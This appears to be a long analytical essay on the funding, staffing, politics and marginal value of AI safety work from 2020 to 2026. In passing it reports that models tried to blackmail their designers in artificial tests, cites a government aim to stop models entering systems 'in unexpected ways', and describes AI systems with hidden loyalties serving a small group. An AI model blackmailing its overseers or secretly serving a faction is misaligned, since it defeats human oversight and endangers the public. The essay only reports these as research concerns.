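The narrow definition covers alignment and control research when counting people, and philanthropic grants for AI safety when counting money. The broad definition adds governance, advocacy, government institutes and the companies' own safety work. In the table, the low figure for money under the broad definition is the sum of the lower estimate of grants, $100 million for governments, and the cost of companies' safety staff. The high figure is the sum of the full commitments, $200 million for governments, and a tenth of research spending at five companies of Anthropic's size. That share of research spending accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two figures. None of the totals includes unsold shares or pledges for later years.

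| Measure | Low | High | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, narrow | 600 (September 2025) | 1,000 (2026) | Governance and advocacy; the low figure also misses many company staff |
| People, broad | 1,400 (2025–26) | about 3,000 (2025) | Trainees; the low figure also misses many academics and Chinese groups |
| Money a year, narrow | $1.2 billion (2026 spending) | $1.8 billion (2026 commitments) | Governments, companies and small private donors |
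| Money a year, broad | $1.7 billion (2026) | $12 billion (2026) | Academic research paid for by ordinary science budgets; the low figure also omits companies' computing power |

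## What governments and the public have done about AI risk since 2023

Governments pay for only a small part of AI safety work, perhaps $100–200 million a year through their safety institutes. Since 2023, they have mostly responded to AI risk in other ways, such as laws, agreements with companies, summits and statements. Some of these make people act to prevent a catastrophe, while others only show that officials know about the danger. Polls are similarly hard to interpret, because someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

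### The rise and retreat of 2023–2025

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of other executives and researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, President Biden ordered companies training the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Days later, 28 countries, including the US and China, met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the US each announced a safety institute that week.

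Official interest then fell sharply. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In February the US and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The retreat did much less damage to safety work itself. The British institute kept testing models under its new name. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025, and California passed a law on advanced AI in September 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, a regular scientific assessment commissioned at the Bletchley summit, also continued. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their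 most capable models in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn them into law.

### Laws, promises and statements in 2026

The strongest American measures are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the most serious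 risks.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House statement, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), says the controls should monitor models' alignment and keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways".

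International measures are weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). China's economic planning agency promised the same month to speed up AI legislation, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global agreement on AI oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

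| When | What should happen | Who should do it | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since January 2026 | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 15 days | Large developers, under California's SB 53 | Binding duty |
| By 31 December 2026 | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls | The six companies in the White House Accord | Voluntary promise |
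| From 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Large developers, under New York's RAISE Act | Binding duty |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for controls in place; aim to hold a board review | The six companies in the White House Accord | Voluntary promise |
| By November 2027 | Develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | All countries, at the UN Secretary-General's request | Speech |
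| From 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Large developers, under Illinois's SB 315 | Binding duty |
| No date | Allow outside testing "where appropriate"; share alerts about serious incidents | Signatories of the Paris Call | Voluntary promise |
| No date | Pass AI laws faster; set safety standards from development to retirement | The Chinese government | Speech |

The main programmes of funded work are still the government institutes, which do research and testing directly. The laws and promises create work only indirectly, when companies have to hire people to comply.

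California's law requires a company to follow its own published plan, but does not set a level of safety that the plan must achieve. Most leading developers had already published such plans, so complying may take little new research. Violating a plan is now punishable, though the penalties are small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on research and development every half hour. A company may worry more about public embarrassment over a violation than about the fine.

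The accord could create more jobs, and sooner. If each of the six companies added 20 people to an internal team and paid for ten outside auditors, they would add 180 people, about an eighth of the low estimate of 1,400 for the whole field. But a company could meet the first deadline by giving its existing safety staff a new title. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board review. The audits that Illinois requires are more than a year away.

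Public statements are the hardest category to value. The Bletchley declaration was only a statement, but the same summit also produced two institutes and an international scientific report. The Chinese and UN statements could lead to something similar, but so far they have added nobody to the field, so they should count for almost nothing in an estimate of how neglected AI safety is today.

### What the public thinks

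Americans' overall concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, though it has grown among young adults. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). That share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026.

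Much of this concern has little to do with catastrophe. In the same survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. A Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 found that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, according to Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

Pollsters have also asked directly about human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36 percent in a smaller poll reported by MarketingProfs. A later YouGov poll found concern higher than in March 2025. In October 2025 a Yahoo News and YouGov survey asked how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent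 said somewhat or very likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey in which 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It was published on 30 September, soon after widely reported warnings about AI agents acting on their own.

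| Poll of US adults | What people could say they were concerned about, or thought likely | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 (20,810 people) | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 (1,989) | The same | 43% |
| YouGov, November–December 2024 (1,110) | The same | 36% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 (1,770) | Likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
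| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The first three rows use the same question and show a real fall in concern. The 73 percent figure comes from a differently worded question. Something that "could potentially threaten" survival is a much milder prospect than the end of the human race, so more people can say it concerns them. Concern has probably risen since that fall, but by less than the jump from 36 to 73 percent suggests.

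The newer polls also found support for action on AI risk. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When asked to choose, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

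People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, so these answers don't show how much they would sacrifice for safety or whether it would change their vote. In November 2026, a survey of about 80,000 voters asked for the most important issue facing the country. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. AI was therefore the top issue for at most about three in ten, and catastrophic risk from AI for fewer still. YouGov also found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

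In 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped decide key races as Democrats won control of Congress. But people can object to a data centre near their home without thinking about extinction, and a company that loses one site can often build on another. Candidates who win on this issue may also have no particular interest in testing models or preventing misuse.

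### If attention fades

The state laws would probably outlast a fall in public interest, because a legislature would have to repeal them or Congress override them. The White House Accord is more fragile because it currently has no legal force, so a company can stop complying without breaking the law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to change that. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

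Worry about AI is also becoming more partisan. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Now 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives are, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If safety becomes one party's cause, a change of government could undo a lot of safety policy at once, as it did in January 2025.

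For someone choosing a career, the possibility of fading attention can make the field more neglected than its present size suggests. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the field stays at 1,400 people and a 40 percent chance that half of them leave. With logarithmic returns, one more person does k/1,400 of good in the first case and k/700 in the second. The expected value is

0.6 × k/1,400 + 0.4 × k/700 = k/1,000.

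A newcomer who is sure to stay should therefore treat the field as if it had 1,000 people. This is lower than the average future size of 1,120 because the newcomer matters most when few others remain. The benefit disappears if the newcomer would leave too, or if fading attention makes the work itself less useful. For instance, if legislators stopped listening and each remaining person could achieve only half as much, the expected value would return to k/1,400.

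Grants and staff numbers in AI safety kept growing through the political retreat of 2025, which suggests that such a retreat need not drive people and money out of the field. The large donors were already committed, and few of them depended on the government in power. A field that relied more on public money or on companies' promises could lose more in such a retreat.

### Organised opposition

Attention to AI risk has also given AI companies and investors a reason to fight back. In the 2026 midterms, they did so mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital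 firm, gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's super PACs also aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed state rules.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic donated to its associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

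More than a quarter of that, about $23 million, went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Some OpenAI employees broke with their leaders and gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the choice between them may have made little difference to AI policy.

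The networks were more cautious after that. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Much of Leading the Future's money went to safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and finds that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

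The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements may win a politician's gratitude, but they do not inform voters about AI. The full $79 million is therefore a generous measure of attention to AI risk, and much of it cannot be counted as work on the problem because it funded the opposing side.

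Opposition changes what neglectedness implies. In a political fight, the value of another dollar depends on what opponents spend as well as on what allies spend. A simple model makes the chance of winning equal to a side's share of total spending:

chance of winning = S/(S + O),

where S is spending by supporters of a safety law and O is spending by its opponents. If supporters have $10 million, the model gives these results:

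| Opponents' spending | Supporters' chance of winning | Gain from another $1 million of support |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% | 0.8 percentage points |
| $10 million | 50% | 2.4 percentage points |
| $100 million | 9% | 0.8 percentage points |

Some opposition makes an extra dollar more useful because it puts the result in doubt, but a great deal of opposition makes it less useful again. The safety side's budget is the same in every row, so counting only its money would miss this difference. The midterms are a reason not to take the model too literally, because Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much super PAC money for him as against him.

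Opponents can also make earlier work less valuable. If Congress passed weak national rules that overrode state laws, the duties in California, New York and Illinois could all disappear, and campaigners would have to start again in Congress, where opponents are stronger. This remains possible despite the election results, because Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the vote and companies can lobby Congress directly.

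## Whether an extra person or dollar in AI safety now does less good

If the value of the next dollar depended only on how much others spend, it would have fallen a long way since 2020. The world spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI that year, and in 2026 it will spend about $1.2 billion, or $1.8 billion counting everything funders expect to commit. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do between a 24th and a 36th as much good as it did in 2020. If marginal value falls with the square root of spending, it would do a fifth or a sixth as much.

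| What is counted | Growth since 2020 | Value of the next unit compared with 2020, logarithmic returns | The same, square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent in the year | 24 times | 4% | 20% |
| Money committed in the year | 36 times | 3% | 17% |
| All money spent to date | 15 times | 7% | 26% |
| People | 4.7 times | 21% | 46% |

The third row suits research whose results last. It assumes that the field had spent $200 million in total by the end of 2020, and that annual spending then rose steadily to $1.2 billion, bringing the total to about $3 billion.

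Money has lost more value than labour because spending has grown faster than the workforce, which went from about 300 people to 1,400. A dollar now funds about a fifth as much of a person's work as it did in 2020, and that work is added to a field nearly five times as large. Multiplying these two changes gives the 24-fold fall in the value of a dollar. But some of the extra spending per person buys computing power for experiments. If that makes researchers more productive, a dollar has lost less value than the table suggests.

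### What could make up for the growth

The table holds constant k, which stands for how important and tractable the problem is. For the next dollar to do as much good as in 2020, k must have risen by a factor of 24 to 36 with logarithmic returns, or five to six on the slower curve. For the next person, k must have risen by a factor of 4.7 with logarithmic returns, or 2.2 on the slower curve.

Three changes may have raised the value of an extra person or dollar: the danger is closer, researchers understand it better, and politicians are more willing to act. If their effects multiply, each must have raised that value roughly threefold to offset the fall in the value of money under logarithmic returns. But few projects benefit from all three. For example, politicians' willingness to act does little for someone studying the inner workings of a language model. If a project benefits from only two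 of the changes, each must have raised its value five- or sixfold.

Coefficient Giving says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI grantmaking has also shortened her forecast, because of AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies and her daily use of the technology. But a nearer danger can raise k only so much. Someone who thought in 2020 that there was a 20 percent chance of dangerous AI arriving in time for their work to matter can raise that estimate at most fivefold, to 100 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent can only double it. The people who took the risk most seriously in 2020 therefore have the weakest case that its nearness has made up for the crowding.

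Better research opportunities aren't limited in this way. Models have tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests, so researchers can now study behaviour they could once only imagine. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI was raising the returns to technical safety research, and was "playing catch-up". It didn't say how much the returns had risen. A fivefold rise in k since 2020 is easy to believe, but a rise of 24 or 36 times would require large gains in nearly every factor.

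### A queue of junior researchers

The clearest sign of crowding in AI safety is the number of people trying to enter the field. Fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, says it accepts about 3 percent and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5 percent.

There are far fewer new jobs than fellows. If the field of 1,400 people grows by 21 percent a year, the rate that best fitted McAleese's counts of technical researchers, it adds about 300 jobs in a year. The training programme MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. If the same share of all fellows looked for such work, 1,600 to 2,000 people would compete for those jobs, or five to seven for each. This overstates the competition somewhat, because AI companies hire people whom McAleese's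 list misses and some fellows are counted twice. Clay checked the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships and found that over 10 percent had later done another.

The acceptance rates also exaggerate the crowding, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 percent chance at each of ten programmes has a 26 percent chance of getting into at least one. Many programmes also leave places unfilled, which suggests that organisers run out of applicants they consider good enough.

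Some companies offer jobs that pay $1 million a year, which would attract capable applicants who had never heard of effective altruism. An altruist who takes such a job can still do more good than the next candidate by being better at it or more willing to object when the company cuts corners.

### Two to five times as good as what?

People who think AI safety still needs money often cite Coefficient Giving's October 2025 statement that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

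That claim compares two donors in the same year, so both donors' dollars could still do much less good than they used to. If Good Ventures' marginal dollar does a 24th as much good as it did in 2020, an outside donor's does between a twelfth and a fifth as much. Diminishing returns might even explain part of the gap, since a funder that has gone further down its list of projects has a worse marginal grant.

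Part of the multiple comes from what Coefficient Giving calls implicit matching. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else can unlock about a dollar more from the foundation. Suppose a grantee does v times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar does v units of good. The unlocked dollar does v units too, but it would have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the donor's total effect is

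v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1.

A grantee that is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant gives the outside donor a multiple of two, and one that is three times as good gives a multiple of five. If the grantee is only as good as the marginal grant, the match adds nothing. The claim therefore doesn't require projects five times better than those Good Ventures funds.

Some of the gaps may also have closed since October 2025. Longview Philanthropy may direct almost six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million across all causes.

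AI safety still depends heavily on one funder. Based on the totals in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving supplied about 73 percent of the listed funding in 2025 and expects to supply about 55 percent in 2026. A project it turns down has few other funders to approach. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post from when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, lists work the organisation was funding only partly or not at all. The list includes probably more than 20 think tanks outside the US that don't want to appear under American influence; political campaigns, which foundations can't contribute to; and most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason. A donor who disagrees with the funder about any of these can do far more good, in their own judgment, than the size of the field implies.

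### The people who give the money away

Coefficient Giving's technical grants provide the most direct evidence that returns have held up. Mendel (2025) reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* that his team there tripled its staff in a year and raised its grants from $40 million to over $140 million. The team thinks the distribution of impact per dollar "stayed about the same", for marginal grants as well as the best ones. If returns were logarithmic, though, the next dollar would have lost nearly half its value, because total AI safety funding nearly doubled over the same period, going by the lower estimate for 2024.

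Mendel's explanation is that grantmakers help create good proposals as well as judge them. One researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing power. After several conversations, Mendel gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million to try something more ambitious, and they went on to found Theorem, a company that checks mathematically whether software does what it should. In his view, the team still had good projects to fund because nobody had previously had time to look for them.

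The evidence has weaknesses. The team was judging its own recent grants, in a post that asked people to apply for jobs on the team. The evidence also stops in 2025, before Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its AI safety commitments. And because staff and money grew together, it doesn't show that more money alone would have done as well.

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants as their main job, according to a rough estimate from March 2026. Dividing $1.8 billion among them gives $30–60 million each. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. So the main effect of the hire is that money goes out sooner. If funding work now is worth 25% more than funding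 the same work a year later, moving $30 million a year earlier is worth about as much as an extra $7.5 million. Choosing better grants would add to that.

A commenter who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to square with what grantees were saying. If money was sitting idle, why could the commenter name five well-known organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million? Coefficient Giving's reply gave several possible reasons:

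- The organisation wants money from other sources, which is scarcer.
- More money would do some good there, but less than Coefficient Giving's other options.
- The organisation recently became able to use more, and nobody has had time to check.
- It is waiting in the queue for a larger grant.

The second reason is what a funder would see if returns were diminishing, and the last two are what it would see if there were a staff shortage. An outsider sees only a good organisation asking for money, and can't tell which explanation applies.

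Coefficient Giving has tried to work around the shortage of grantmakers by making bigger grants with fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs the active consent of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. This approach lets each grantmaker distribute more money, but gives colleagues less chance to catch mistakes.

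Another view is that the funder lacks the right expertise, however many people it employs. A commenter on Mendel's post argued that most of its grantmakers don't have good technical models of the hardest parts of alignment, and that a grantmaker with such models could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. If so, most of the field's growth has done little to solve those problems, and an extra dollar spent on them still does almost as much good as it did before.

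### Too many juniors and too few seniors

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a field with many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Even with money available, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision.

An invented example shows how much the value of an extra person or dollar can vary. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, who each do 3 units of good a year, and 600 juniors who want jobs. Each senior can supervise four juniors, and each supervised junior does 1 unit of good a year. Only 400 juniors can work, so the other 200 wait.

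| What is added | What happens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One junior | Joins the queue | 0 |
| $1 million for junior salaries | Nobody can supervise the new hires | 0 |
| One senior | Works, and supervises four juniors from the queue | 7 units |
| $1 million to hire a senior from outside the field for $500,000 and four juniors for $125,000 each | The same | 7 units |

The two sums of $1 million do very different amounts of good, though each is the same share of the field's budget. Any single figure for "the value of another dollar in AI safety" is an average over cases like these. However, the table covers only one year, so it leaves out the experience juniors gain later. Training juniors is how the field gets its next seniors if dangerous AI is ten years away, but most of them won't be ready if it is three years away.

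Managers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management a substantial bottleneck, because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research rather than manage it. It says project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. An organisation without a good head of operations may also be unable to take on researchers it could afford to pay. The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker and mostly anecdotal.

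If money is so plentiful, employers could pay managers more. The way they hire may be part of why they don't. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and that another routinely found at least 20 candidates in each round who seemed immediately qualified. Yet posts stay empty for months, and some organisations would rather leave one empty than risk the wrong hire. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

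*New talent is coming to AI safety* has a skewed sample, because most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article about problems with hiring. Employers also had some reason to be cautious, since candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials at one organisation. Still, the interviews suggest that some of the shortage exists because employers fail to recognise suitable people who are already applying. A manager with 15 years' experience could do a lot of good in an AI safety job, but not by spending a year on unsuccessful applications.

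### Political openings and AI that does research

Political openings raise the value of people who can use them before they close. The companies in the White House accord are due to settle minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, so a specialist who trains until 2028 will be too late to help. According to MATS, many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know how government works, and they can learn much of it only by working there. Political openings therefore raise the value of former officials and legislative staff the most, and students the least. Among donors, they raise the value of individuals more than foundations, because individuals can give to campaigns that foundations can't support.

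Suppose AI that can do research makes research work ten times cheaper, so everyone's budget buys ten times as much. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is then worth a tenth as much, but a dollar buys ten times as many units, so the next dollar does as much good as before. On the square-root curve, an extra unit is worth about a third as much, so the next dollar does about three times as much good as before. On either curve, an extra person who can do only what the AI does becomes much less valuable, while an extra dollar does at least as much good as before.

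MacAskill makes a similar point in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. Once AI can fill a role, an organisation can buy as much of that labour as it can afford, without running a hiring round or settling for weaker candidates. How much good extra money does then depends less on finding suitable people to hire. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, some staff at the leading AI companies expect AI to automate all AI research within a year or two.

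Until then, AI may make the shortage of senior people worse. The employers that MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and most of the technical organisations expected people who can start entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up.

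Cheaper research in the future is a reason for donors to wait. Coefficient Giving thinks the case for giving now is stronger, because organisations need time to hire and plan, and couldn't absorb a large sum as soon as AI labour became cheap. The expected windfall from AI companies is another reason to give early. Pollard cites a rough estimate that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. If 2 percent of that went to AI safety, the field's annual spending would rise from $1.2 billion to about $1.9 billion, and an extra dollar would do nearly 40 percent less good, assuming logarithmic returns.

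A crash in the AI industry could make an extra dollar do more good. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, since many of the field's funders hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter reported that Claude had put the chance at 10 percent, but said their own guess would have been higher. If the field's funding also fell by 80 percent, logarithmic returns would make the next dollar five times as valuable. A crash might also mean that dangerous AI was further off, which would offset some of that gain. Still, the possibility of a crash gives donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI a reason to keep some money in reserve.

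### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Funders already hold much of the evidence. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones". If it published the scores and dates of these proposals, without the applicants' names, outsiders could see whether the score needed to win funding has fallen as the budget has grown. A fall would be strong evidence of diminishing returns, provided the scores meant the same thing each year. Assessors could check this by rescoring old and new proposals without knowing when each arrived. Manifund's *Trace*, the closest thing to a public record, is a database of grants drawn from public sources, so it doesn't include the proposals funders turned down.

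Researchers could also follow projects that scored just above and just below the funding cutoff. The two groups should be nearly equal in quality, so any later difference would mostly come from the money. The marginal grant achieved little if the rejected projects found other funding and did just as well, but it probably mattered if they closed. The same comparison would work for fellowships. MATS has surveyed 123 former fellows about their careers, but responding was voluntary, and MATS cautions that fellows' own views of the programme's effect on them are "not a controlled estimate". In 2026 it moved to a central review of applications, which should make it easier to compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

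These comparisons could miss rare successes. MATS grew out of a student side project that received a $250,000 grant in 2019. It had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff at that point. The bulletin lists 226 Coefficient Giving grants in 2025, and only some of them will have been near the funding cutoff. If one such grant in several hundred does most of the good, a few dozen cases on either side of the cutoff would probably not include it. Researchers would also have to measure outcomes such as jobs and published work, because they can't observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe.

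With little effort, employers could collect more useful data for people choosing a career by recording how long each post stays empty and how far the person they hire outscored the runner-up. If that gap were tiny for junior researchers and large for research managers, a newcomer would learn more from it than from any estimate of the size of the field.

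## Which AI problems remain neglected and whether they can absorb more effort

AI safety research has grown mostly in a few subjects. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, identified 2,182 safety papers at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 percent of them. Only one paper was mainly about AI welfare. Roughly 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while 80,000 Hours puts the number for many other AI risks "in the tens".

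A field may be that small because people have overlooked it, or because nobody yet knows what more people would do there.

### AI welfare

People could misjudge AI welfare in either direction. Companies might mistreat enormous numbers of AI systems that can suffer because everyone assumes they can't. Society might also spend a lot on the needs of systems that it wrongly believes are suffering, or drop safety measures that it mistakes for cruelty. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* cites a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 philosophers. Fewer than 1 percent said some AI systems of the time were conscious, but nearly 40 percent were inclined to think some future ones would be.

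As of early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of maybe a few dozen people working on the most important questions and of little money set aside for them. That count is nearly three years old and leaves out the many academics who study consciousness in general.

Funders have since taken an interest. In 2025 the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview Philanthropy coordinates, issued the first large call for proposals on AI consciousness and moral status, according to *Digital minds in 2025*. Longview's *Request for Proposals*, issued with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, offers to fund new organisations and give some of them free operational help. Longview took applications for another round until 10 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*. The field now has regular meetings too, and *The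 Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude’s constitution* (2026) lists a February summit with several talks on AI consciousness and another planned for April in New York.

Money may not be what AI welfare research lacks most, since some of its central questions belong to the philosophy of mind and remain unsettled after decades of work. 80,000 Hours ranks AI welfare below its top problems, partly because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on the issue. Researchers can still prepare advice for companies and officials, who will have to decide how to treat AI systems before anyone knows whether those systems are conscious.

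### Power concentration

A coup normally needs soldiers, officials and judges to go along with it, and any of them can refuse. AI could do their jobs and remove that protection. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, also describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would seem to work normally while serving one person or a small group. If governments and armies depended on such systems, whoever they served could take over with hardly any human help.

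In December 2025 Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on this risk at a handful of organisations, with even fewer doing so full-time. A 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen and names three main groups, including the writer's own. Both counts leave out the courts, legislatures, journalists and civil society groups that already spend much of their time keeping power divided. Some of their work would also help against AI-enabled coups.

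Funding for work on extreme power concentration has grown faster than the workforce. In September 2025 the only public grant round Hadshar knew of was worth $4 million, though some private funding existed. Longview Philanthropy expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year under its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026. Two grants at the top of that range would match the earlier round. The request covered twelve areas, including ways to detect secret loyalties, AI that refuses illegal orders, and chains of command for autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute has also funded a project to measure how AI concentrates power under different kinds of government.

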